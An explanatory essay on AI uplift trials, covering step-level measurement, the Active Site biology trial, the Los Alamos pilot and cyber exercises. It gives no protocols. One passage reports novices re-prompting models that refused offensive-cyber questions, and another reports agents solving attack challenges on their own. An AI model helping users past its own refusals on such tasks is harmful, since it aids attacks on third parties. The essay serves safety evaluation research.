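# Finding the Steps Where AI Assistance Changes Success in Multi-Step Procedures

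## What a final success rate leaves out

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how access to artificial intelligence changes what people can do. Researchers give some participants an AI system, usually a chatbot based on a large language model, and compare how well they do on a task with how well others do on the same task without it. Such studies have covered software engineering, law, medicine, education, cybersecurity and laboratory biology. Governments and AI companies now use the results to help judge how dangerous a new model might be and what protections it needs.

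*Uplift* here means the change in human performance caused by access to an AI system, compared with a stated alternative such as the internet alone. The change can be negative, although the word suggests improvement. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) gave a random selection of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI for tasks from their occupation. Productivity rose by 26 to 31 percentage points on tasks beyond their formal training. But in a trial with 2,379 undergraduates, reported in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations among sections of the same course, just over a third of the typical spread in grades. Because of results like this, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "human uplift study" a misnomer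 in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, though they keep the term because the field has settled on it.

People use "uplift" in different ways. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) focus on harmful uplift, the ability to do damage that a model gives someone beyond what conventional tools allow. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has applied the term to the improvement of one model over an earlier one, which is a comparison of models rather than a measurement of people.

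The measured uplift from an AI system depends as much on what people would use instead as on the system itself. A programmer without an AI coding assistant still has autocomplete, and a home cook without a chatbot still has recipe videos. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running uplift studies. They reported that some studies limit the comparison group to basic internet search, while others offer it human experts or different software. The same chatbot could therefore provide a large uplift over a printed manual but none over a patient teacher.

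### Why researchers randomise

Suppose members of a hobby club build radios from kits, and those who choose to use a chatbot finish more often. The chatbot may have helped, or the most motivated members may have been the ones who used it and would have finished anyway. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same warning about workplaces, where differences in motivation, or other changes happening at the same time, can make AI look useful when it has had no effect.

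In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets access to the AI system, not the participants. Keen and reluctant people, or skilled and unskilled ones, should therefore appear in similar proportions in each group, or *arm*, of the trial. Researchers can observe each person's result with the AI system or without it, but not both, so they use the arm without AI to estimate how the other arm would have done without it. The difference between the arms' average results estimates the average effect of access. Chance can still produce unbalanced arms, especially in small trials.

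The trial estimates the effect of *access* to the chatbot, so the result includes people who barely opened it. It also includes the effect of expectations, since participants know whether they are talking to an AI system and researchers cannot give them a convincing placebo. Randomisation does not correct for people in the comparison arm secretly using AI. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected such cheating to be much more common than in drug trials, where an untreated patient probably could not get the drug.

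### Why governments and AI developers use the results

For some years AI companies relied heavily on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions for a model. A model that did worse than experts on biology questions seemed unlikely to help a beginner much with dangerous biology. Benchmarks no longer offer that reassurance. In a February 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, a researcher who had helped run a large uplift trial wrote that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score does not show whether a beginner could turn the model's answers into finished work, which an uplift study tests directly.

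Several safety commitments already depend on the idea. Vaccaro and colleagues quote OpenAI's commitment to track whether its models give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating biological threats, which is help they could not have had otherwise. Anthropic and Google have made similar commitments. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic lists uplift trials as part of the evidence it uses to decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. It says it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier, because the result would be unlikely to change its assessment.

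Governments want the evidence too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, lists human uplift studies among its methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It also commissioned the research organisation RAND to run a trial with 157 people. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe the trial in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* and recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide. In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the AI Act. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, names uplift studies as one way for developers to carry out the model evaluations expected under the code.

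An *outcome-only trial* is a randomised trial that records final success or failure but not the steps leading to it. Its result is attractive for decisions like these because it is a simple comparison of success rates with and without AI. If the trial is well run, it gives a good answer to whether access to AI changed the chance of finishing. It is less useful for explaining why the success rates came out as they did, or for predicting what would happen if the AI system improved.

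### Five steps and one number

Take the radio kit again, and suppose that building it has five steps: sorting the parts, reading the diagram, soldering the board, wiring the speaker and tuning. Beginners get each of the four easy steps right 90% of the time. They get the soldering right only 20% of the time. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of finishing a working radio is then the product of the five chances:

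0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.13

About 13% of attempts succeed. The table gives the final rate for several changes that a chatbot might make.

| Effect of the chatbot | Easy steps | Soldering | Working radios |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% each | 20% | 13% |
| Makes all four easy steps certain | 100% each | 20% | 20% |
| Raises soldering by half | 90% each | 30% | 20% |
| Doubles success at soldering | 90% each | 40% | 26% |
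| Doubles success at soldering, halves it at tuning | 90% for three, 45% for tuning | 40% | 13% |

Perfect help with the four steps other than soldering raises the final success rate only from 13% to 20%. Doubling the success rate at soldering alone raises it to 26%, even though most people still fail at that step. If the chatbot made soldering alone certain to succeed, the final rate would be 66%. Soldering is the *bottleneck*, a step whose low success rate limits success in the whole procedure. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating measurement on bottleneck tasks because a small amount of help there could increase successful attacks relatively quickly.

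An uplift can sound larger or smaller depending on how it is stated. A rise in the success rate from 13% to 26% is 13 percentage points. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer to divide the success rate with AI by the rate without it, which gives a ratio of 2 here. The ratio has no finite value when nobody succeeds without AI, and they treat that case as a warning that the model has made a new ability possible.

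Low final rates also make real effects easy to miss. With 100 people in each arm, chance alone typically moves the gap between the arms by about five percentage points. A chatbot that eliminated every error on the four easy steps, which are most of the procedure, would produce a true gap of about seven points, but a trial of that size would more often than not find no significant effect.

Real steps are seldom independent, so the multiplication above is an illustration, not a forecast. Sometimes one step physically requires the one before it. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten beginners a task of about three days in which each phase depended on success in the previous one. Steps can also be linked because the same person does them all. If the 20 people in every 100 who can solder are careful workers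 who also get every other step right, then 20% finish without help, and getting everyone through the four easy steps would not raise that figure.

AI assistance can itself create links between steps. In the cybersecurity trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices gained most on the first questions of each exercise. The researchers interpret this as "onboarding" uplift, in which early help gave people some mixture of basic skill and motivation that carried them further into the exercise. If they are right, part of the benefit of help at the first step appears at later ones.

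### Three questions that remain open

A final success rate alone does not show which step the AI system changed, how it changed that step, or whether harm at one step offset help at another.

Two rows of the table end at 20%, one where the chatbot perfected every step except the soldering and one where it improved only the soldering. A trial that records only the final outcome cannot tell these chatbots apart. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that the success-or-failure results of its own trial, run by the research group Active Site, "do not capture partial progress". The obvious remedy is to record *step-level outcomes*, meaning a pass or fail for each part of a longer procedure, or the furthest point each person reached. Several experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues favoured this kind of measurement for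 complex tasks.

Even then, early failures leave little data on the later steps. If soldering comes third, about 81 of every 100 beginners reach it and only 16 get past it, so researchers see 16 attempts at wiring the speaker. Those 16 are not a random sample of the people who started, which complicates any comparison between arms. Romero-Severson and colleagues therefore argue for a *segmented design*, in which people can attempt a later part of a procedure even if they failed an earlier one. In the radio trial, the organisers would give a correctly soldered board to anyone who had ruined theirs.

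Offsetting effects are harder to notice because they can leave the final rate unchanged. In the last row of the table, the chatbot doubles success at soldering but halves it at tuning, perhaps because it keeps recommending the wrong setting, so the final rate stays at 13%. A reader who saw only that rate might conclude that AI makes no difference to radio building, even though a new version that corrected only the tuning advice would double the number of working radios. In practice the effects need not cancel exactly, but help and hindrance do occur together. Participants in the pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues used an AI system that may have helped them, but they complained that its long, overly detailed answers slowed them down.

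A final success rate does not show how AI assistance affected the result. A chatbot might improve someone's soldering by explaining the technique, spotting a bad joint in a photograph or persuading a discouraged beginner to try again. A failure can also have different causes. The Active Site trial found no significant difference in final success, which some readers attributed to the novices' lack of hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chat transcripts and found that the AI systems had often given wrong advice. The hands-on skill in question is *tacit knowledge*, which people can use but cannot fully put into words. For example, an experienced hobbyist can feel when a joint is hot enough but may be unable to explain how.

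Evidence about mechanisms has to come from more than the final result. In the study of the AI tutor, Liu and colleagues also tracked students' participation in the university's online learning system. Participation fell by 0.90 standard deviations, which suggests that the tutor drew students away from activities that had been helping them. Records of what people did on the way to an outcome, called *process data*, include chat logs, screen recordings, notes and observers' records.

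Researchers use other methods to study the thinking behind people's actions. *Cognitive task analysis* is a family of interview and observation methods for finding the decisions, cues and knowledge behind skilled performance. Researchers can also ask people to report their thoughts during the task (concurrently) or afterward (retrospectively). A transcript of these reports is a *verbal protocol*. Having to talk may change how well people perform, an effect called *reactivity*. The reports may also lack *veridicality*, the accuracy and completeness with which a report reflects what someone thought.

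*Within-case process tracing* here means the political science method of testing rival explanations of a single case, such as why one negotiation collapsed, against the evidence each would be expected to leave. In psychology, "process tracing" instead means recording a person's behaviour during a decision, such as which pages they opened, in what order and for how long.

Suppose a participant in the AI arm builds a radio that makes no sound. Process tracing as psychologists use it would record each question the builder asked the chatbot and each pause over the diagram. Within-case process tracing would start from two rival explanations, that the chatbot named the wrong part or that the builder soldered badly. If the chatbot named the wrong part, that part's number should be in the chat log and the part should be on the board. If the soldering was bad, the board should have the right part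 and a joint that does not conduct. The first method can supply evidence for the second, but even a complete record does not by itself settle why the radio is silent.

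## Trials that record success step by step

The largest laboratory trial to record step-level outcomes took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five molecular biology tasks. About half of the participants worked with AI. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026. The two arms completed the main sequence of tasks at nearly the same low rate, but the AI arm did better at almost every step.

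### The Active Site trial

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI, and then a computer program assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm. Both arms could use search engines, YouTube, textbooks and scientific papers, and could read online forums but not post questions. The AI arm could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Filters blocked AI tools for the internet arm, and only four people in it later reported using one.

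When the trial began, the available models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. The researchers added GPT-5 on August 7 and Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally stop them from answering dangerous biology questions. The trial therefore does not show how much help people would have received with the filters on.

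The tasks were micropipetting (measuring out very small volumes of liquid), cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the core sequence, which used low-risk materials to model how scientists make a virus from a genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find their own methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

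The assessors did not know who had used AI. Participants submitted their samples under codes, and two couriers with no role in the analysis collected them, so that staff could test samples from both arms in mixed batches. Participants knew which arm they were in.

The researchers set a standard for success and an intermediate milestone for each task. The table gives the share of people in each arm who reached them.

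| Task | Milestone, AI arm | Milestone, internet arm | Success, AI arm | Success, internet arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | – | – | 81.8% | 77.6% |
| Cell culture | 75.3% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 28.6% | 23.7% | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 13.0% | 13.2% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| RNA quantification | 18.2% | 9.2% | 10.4% | 6.6% |
| All three core tasks | – | – | 5.2% | 6.6% |

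The bottom row shows the main outcome, which only four people in the AI arm and five in the internet arm achieved. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The clearest sign that AI helped came in cell culture, where the AI arm's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher. The P value was 0.059, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and came from a one-sided test, which checks only for benefit. A two-sided test, which also checks for harm, would roughly double the value. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap was wider (79.7% in the AI arm against 62.5%) and statistically significant. But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew which arm they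 were in, so the arms in this subgroup may no longer be comparable.

The AI arm also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average. The averages count people who never succeeded as still trying when the trial ended, so the difference partly reflects the AI arm's higher success rate as well as any gain in speed. Those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts with AI and four without.

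The results for virus production show that an intermediate measurement is not always a step people must pass to succeed. In the AI arm, 14 people met the standard for success but only ten reached the milestone, so at least four succeeded without reaching it. The milestone and the final standard measured different things, and the researchers lowered the final standard after the trial, before they learned which participants had used AI.

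Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. For the core sequence they estimated a ratio of 1.32, although the AI arm had completed the sequence slightly less often. The estimate is above 1 because the model also uses results from the other tasks, which is reasonable if AI has broadly similar effects on all of them.

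### Why 21 steps are not 21 findings

Hong and colleagues also divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. The first step of each task was the participant's own report of having started. In most tasks, the next steps involved requests for materials, and the later ones involved the quality of the product. The AI arm had a higher completion rate at every step except the last step of molecular cloning.

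Active Site's web summary of the trial, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives the count as 16 of 17. The two counts are compatible. The summary probably leaves out the five RNA quantification steps and covers only the three core tasks, which account for 17 of the 22 steps and include the one step where the AI arm was behind.

The steps depend heavily on one another, so they can't be treated as 22 separate coin tosses, which would give 21 or more heads about once in 180,000 tries. Suppose that 80 people in one arm and 60 in the other start building a radio, and that in both arms half of those who attempt each later step pass it. Then 80, 40, 20 and 10 people pass the successive steps in the first arm, and 60, 30, 15 and about 7 in the second. The first arm is ahead at all four steps, although the arms differ only in how many people started.

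Chance assignment of a few especially persistent people to one arm could have the same effect. In the Active Site trial, that effect could also have carried over from one task to the next, because the same 153 people attempted all the tasks and had to succeed at cell culture before they could begin virus production.

A count of steps also gives a tiny lead the same weight as a large one, and it depends on the thresholds researchers choose. The 22 steps don't include the virus production milestone that the researchers chose before the trial. They used a lower threshold on the same measurement instead. The AI arm was ahead at the lower threshold, but ten people in each arm reached the milestone.

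The researchers' main analysis of the steps avoids counting people repeatedly within a task. It gives each person one result per task, the furthest step reached, and applies an *ordinal regression*. This is a statistical model for outcomes that have an order but no fixed distance between them, since getting from step 1 to step 2 may be much easier than getting from step 5 to step 6. The model works with odds, meaning the chance of getting beyond a step divided by the chance of not getting beyond it. For every step, it assumes that

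odds of getting beyond the step with AI = *R* × odds of getting beyond it without AI

where *R*, the odds ratio, is the same at every step. Suppose that 80% of radio builders without AI get beyond reading the diagram and 20% get beyond soldering. Their odds are 4 and 0.25. If *R* is 2, the odds with AI are 8 and 0.5, so 89% get beyond the diagram and 33% get beyond soldering. An *R* above 1 means that people with AI tend to get further.

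Using a single *R* for the whole task pools evidence from every step, so the analysis can detect effects that a comparison of final success rates would miss. However, it cannot show at which step the AI changed success. If a chatbot helped people at the start of a task and misled them at the end, the estimate would combine both effects. Molecular cloning may be such a case, since the AI arm led until the last step and then fell behind.

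Hong and colleagues fitted the model separately to each of the four tasks. The probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 80.9% to 96.4%. At the lower end, there is still a nearly one in five chance that AI made no difference or held people back. All four estimates favor AI, but they are not independent because they describe the same participants. Together they are fair evidence that AI helped novices make progress, but much weaker evidence about where it helped.

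### What the logs and surveys add

The researchers also recorded what participants asked for, searched for and typed. In molecular cloning, people with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Judging from the chat logs, this may be because the models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning, although they gave usable step-by-step guidance for cell culture. If the researchers had recorded only the requests, and not whether the materials were correct, they would have counted the earlier requests as a benefit of AI.

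In the exit surveys, both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone perform a technique may convey tacit knowledge better than reading about it. The comparison is slightly biased against the AI models because people in the AI arm divided their time among models from three companies, while YouTube is one website.

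Over the eight weeks, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the work had probably not become more discouraging for one arm than the other.

Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of words that language models process). Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, but this is weak evidence that using AI more makes no difference. The estimated odds ratio for a substantial increase in use (one standard deviation) was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so a strong benefit remains possible. People may also consult a chatbot more when they are struggling, which would hide any benefit. The number of images people uploaded did not predict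 success either, and 40% of the AI arm never uploaded any.

The UK's AI Security Institute reports the opposite pattern in its own laboratory studies, where novices with access to a language model could succeed at hard tasks and those who interacted with it more during the experiment were more likely to do so. But its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, does not give the studies' sample sizes, success rates or model names. It also does not state how novices without AI performed, so readers cannot calculate the uplift. The amount each person used the AI was not randomly assigned in either case, so the two patterns may have more to do with who chose to use it than with how it affected them.

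### What the researchers had expected

The Active Site researchers decided how many people to recruit using success rates they had estimated from simulations based on pilot work. These estimates were badly wrong for two of the three core tasks.

| Task | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, observed | AI arm, assumed | AI arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
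| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The researchers were also wrong about where AI would help. They had assumed that it would raise success most in molecular cloning, by 27 percentage points, and least in cell culture, by five. In the trial, the largest gain was in cell culture, and there was none in cloning. Hong and colleagues write that people without AI did much better at cell culture than anticipated. They must mean some other expectation, because the 53% they had assumed for this group when planning the trial was almost exactly right.

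Lower success rates left the trial with little power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. The trial was large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%. At the completion rate the internet arm achieved, it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Even fewer participants would have finished if success at one task had been unrelated to success at the others. Multiplying the observed rates for the three tasks gives about 1% for the internet arm and 2% for the AI arm, compared with the 6.6% and 5.2% who finished. Part of the difference arises because participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could start virus production. The rest suggests that the same few people tended to succeed at all three tasks.

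Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of beginners would complete the core tasks without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% and 16%. The virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, although they knew the laboratory work best. The ranking of the groups is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. The virologists mainly misjudged how well beginners would do without AI, since their two medians differed by ten points, compared with eight for the superforecasters.

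### The Los Alamos pilot

The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues was much smaller, with ten beginners who worked at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use ChatGPT with OpenAI's o1 model, which is older than the systems in the Active Site trial. Each person could attempt a common laboratory procedure twice, with each day of the three-day procedure marked pass or fail. The researchers then tested the finished samples to confirm that the procedure had worked.

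| Stage | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Day one, first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Day two, first attempt | 1 of 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Day three, first attempt | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |
| All days, within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Confirmed by the final test | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

Most of the failures came on day two, and so did most of the difference between the groups. A trial that recorded only final outcomes would have missed this. But three people passing with ChatGPT and one without it is weak evidence of an effect. If ChatGPT had made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in its favour more than a third of the time. By the end of the study, only one more person had succeeded with ChatGPT than without it.

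According to the published text, one of the four people in the internet group who made a second attempt succeeded, but the table shows that two passed. The paper's total for both attempts, three of five, matches the table. One of those two people failed the final test, which may explain the lower figure in the text.

The pass rates also reflect help from an expert, who assisted participants when they were stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt, so that everyone could get through as much of the procedure as possible. This gave the researchers more to observe at the later stages, but the results don't show what beginners could have done without this help. Romero-Severson and colleagues treat the study as a test of method and conclude that the procedure was too easy without AI to reveal much uplift.

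The researchers' observations of people at work may be more useful than the pass rates. While designing the study, they had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT that could watch through a camera and talk. It often invented controls on the laboratory equipment, confidently telling people to press a red button on a machine that had none. People also found the camera and the voice distracting, and mostly fell back on written instructions. The researchers switched to o1, using only text, and it did not seem to invent buttons.

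A record of passes and failures would not have revealed this. Someone who lost time looking for the button but recovered would have passed, and someone who gave up would have failed, just like someone who mishandled a sample. The researchers did not report how often the error occurred or whether it caused any failures, so its effect on success is plausible but unmeasured. They thought the point where people, AI and equipment interact was also a promising place for safeguards.

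### Plans scored part by part

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, and took a team of four more than a year. Developers have more often tested whether AI helps people write a plan, which experts can score part by part.

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early example, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. The participants answered separate questions about different stages of a harmful project, and experts scored the answers on ten-point scales for qualities such as accuracy and completeness. With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points. OpenAI described the uplift as mild at most and too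 small to be conclusive. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is mainly useful as an example of how developers began to score such plans.

Scores like these can show which part of a plan improved if researchers report the parts separately. An average can mislead. A plan for a radio could have excellent instructions for everything except the power supply and earn a high average, but the radio would not work. In a trial reported in Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates planned a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned fractional scores of 0.64, compared with 0.37 for those who had only the internet. The gain was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully viable. Here too, readers can't tell from the 0.64 alone whether the missing part was a detail or something the plan could not work without.

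The UK institute's scoring gives more weight to missing parts. Laboratory protocols are scored out of ten, and a score below five means that the protocol lacks at least one essential component. People without a scientific background wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with AI and others with only the internet. UK AISI found that the odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The success rate rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20% had succeeded without AI, for instance, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that 54% succeeded with it. The institute also had some protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that its scores matched real results.

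These effects are much larger than those in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and wrote code on a computer, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. This contrast would be expected if AI helps more with planning than with carrying out the plan, but it could also come from differences in the studies' participants, models, tasks or scoring. None of the trials followed the same people from a written plan to a finished experiment.

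### Cybersecurity exercises and newer models

Success at each step is easy to measure in cybersecurity because a computer can check each answer immediately. In the trial that the UK institute commissioned from RAND, participants worked through three simulated attacks, each made up of a series of questions. Aguirre and colleagues tested o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro between September 2025 and January 2026. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with a technical background. The effects on completion were generally not statistically significant.

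Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. This complicates the "onboarding" explanation for novices' larger gains on the first questions, because the two arms can hardly differ on questions that few people in either arm can answer.

Half of the participants with AI also had a model refuse to answer them, and 40% of those needed three or more further attempts. The Active Site participants used models without safety classifiers, so a weak effect at some step in that trial may mean the model was unable to help, while in this one it may mean the model was able to help but refused.

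Researchers can also separate the steps when they test an AI system on its own. One of UK AISI's simulated networks contains nine "flags", hidden pieces of text that prove an attacker has reached a certain point. UK AISI tested models on each of the first three flags in isolation, so a model that failed to find the first could still attempt the second. Models found the easiest of the three increasingly often, but in results published in December 2025 they still rarely found the other two.

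Months later, in April 2026, RAND gave the challenges from its human trial to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models run programs and carry out long tasks. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models solved every challenge in under an hour each, at a total cost of less than $20. The human participants had had eight hours. The person overseeing the models needed no cybersecurity knowledge and did little more than restart stalled processes.

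The study by Sperisen and colleagues had no participants and no comparison arm, so it was not an uplift trial. It still changes how to interpret the earlier step-level results, because that trial measured how far a chatbot's advice helped people through each question, and an AI agent can now answer the questions itself. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on the target system. Anyone measuring the steps of such an attack would have to reset the system between runs, or an agent might get credit for steps it never performed.

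The laboratory results are also becoming out of date, although it is harder to tell how quickly. According to METR, four new frontier models appeared while the Active Site trial was running. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and found that it exceeded every human expert score on its fixed sets of biology questions. But o3 already outperformed most virologists on such questions before the trial began, and novices who could use it completed the core tasks no more often than those who could not.

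After learning the trial's result, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% of the AI arm would complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030. They had been too optimistic about the first trial and may have overcorrected. Clearer explanations of technique from a chatbot might raise the completion rate only slightly, as they expect. The rate could rise much faster if newer models stopped recommending the wrong materials, because that error held people back in a task that fewer than one in five completed.

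## What randomisation can show about a single step

In the Active Site trial's molecular cloning task, 22 people with AI and 18 without it reached the intermediate milestone. Twelve of the 22 (55%) went on to complete the task, compared with 14 of the 18 (78%). Chance could explain a gap of this size among 40 people. Even in a much larger trial, such a gap would not establish that AI misled people at the end of the task, because the trial randomised who got AI but not who reached the milestone. The people who reached it with AI may have differed in other ways from those who reached it without AI.

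### Who reaches the second step

Suppose a radio kit has only two steps, soldering and tuning, and that 100 people attempt it without AI and 100 with it. Randomisation has given each arm the same mix: 40 skilled people, 40 less skilled people and 20 who fail at soldering with or without help. The chatbot's advice gets the less skilled people through soldering but has no effect on tuning, where skilled people succeed 75% of the time and less skilled people 25%.

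| Participants | Solder, no AI | Then tune, no AI | Solder, with AI | Then tune, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 skilled | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 40 less skilled | 0 | 0 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 100 | 40 | 30 | 80 | 40 |

Of the people who reach tuning, 30 of 40 (75%) succeed without AI and 40 of 80 (50%) succeed with it. The chatbot doesn't change anyone's ability to tune a radio, but the pass rate at tuning falls by 25 percentage points because the chatbot let weaker builders reach this step. The share of all participants who finish a working radio rises from 30% to 40%.

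The same distortion can hide a benefit. If the chatbot had also raised success at tuning to 90% among skilled people and 60% among less skilled people, 60 of the 80 would have passed. That is 75%, the same rate as without AI, so the comparison would show no effect even though AI helped both groups a good deal.

Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) give the general rule that comparing people who had the same intermediate result has no valid causal interpretation unless that result was effectively random after adjusting for the treatment and people's measured characteristics. Passing a difficult step is rarely random in this sense.

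Randomisation protects only comparisons that count everyone assigned to each arm. In the example, comparing 80% with 40% gives a sound estimate of the effect of access on soldering, and comparing 40% with 30% does the same for finishing both steps. Only the first comparison isolates a single step, because everyone faced soldering. The second combines the chatbot's effects on soldering and tuning.

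In the Los Alamos pilot, the day-two pass rates on the first attempt were one in four without ChatGPT and three in five with it. The first rate leaves out one person who had already failed on day one, and counting everyone assigned lowers it to one in five. The Active Site success rates and ordinal regression count all 153 people, so they are randomised comparisons, but they compare how far people got rather than how well they handled any one step.

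### People who would have reached the step anyway

Medical researchers face the same problem when patients die before the end of a trial. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, describes a trial of a drug for a fatal nerve disease that aimed to measure patients' quality of life after two years. Comparing the survivors in each arm can mislead, because the drug may have kept some very ill people alive. In 2002 Frangakis and Rubin proposed *principal stratification* as a solution. It groups people by what would happen to them in both arms, rather than by what happened in the arm they were in.

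People building the radio kit fall into four possible groups, or strata: those who would solder successfully with or without the chatbot, only with it, only without it, or in neither case. Assignment to an arm doesn't change a person's group, so randomisation should give both arms similar proportions of each. A fair comparison at tuning is possible only for people who would solder successfully either way, because nobody else reaches tuning in both arms. In the example, these are the 40 skilled builders, who tune successfully 75% of the time in each arm, so the method correctly shows no effect.

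Researchers never see the same person in both arms, so they can't tell who belongs to which group. They often assume *monotonicity*, which here means that AI never causes anyone to fail a step they would otherwise have passed. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* applies this assumption to a trial of remote care for older people. Under it, everyone who survives without the treatment would also have survived with it. Those who survive with the treatment are a mixture of people who would survive either way and people who survive only because of it.

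In the radio trial, monotonicity implies that half of the 80 people who soldered successfully with AI would have done so without it, but researchers can't identify which half. Forty of the 80 went on to tune successfully, and those 40 could include all or none of the people who didn't need AI to solder. The effect of AI on this group's tuning could therefore be anything from a loss of 75 percentage points to a gain of 25. If researchers also assume that this group is at least as good at tuning as those who needed help with soldering, the range narrows to between −25 and +25. Recruiting thousands more participants would not narrow it further.

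Monotonicity is plausible for remote care, but less so for a chatbot that can recommend the wrong part. In Rubin's invented example, the assumption is false because the treatment kills some patients who would otherwise have lived. Among patients who would survive either way, the treatment raises quality of life by 200 points. Yet survivors average 700 points with the treatment and 750 without it, so comparing these averages wrongly suggests that the treatment lowers quality of life. With no extra assumptions, the possible effect on patients who would survive either way ranges from −200 to 200 points. Assuming monotonicity narrows the range to −150 to 0, which excludes the true value of 200.

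Rubin considers it more promising to measure characteristics before treatment begins that predict both who will survive and how well they will do. In his example, patients' initial quality of life separates the four groups clearly enough to recover the correct effect. A skills test before the radio trial could do the same. Measurements taken later do not help in the same way because the treatment may have changed them.

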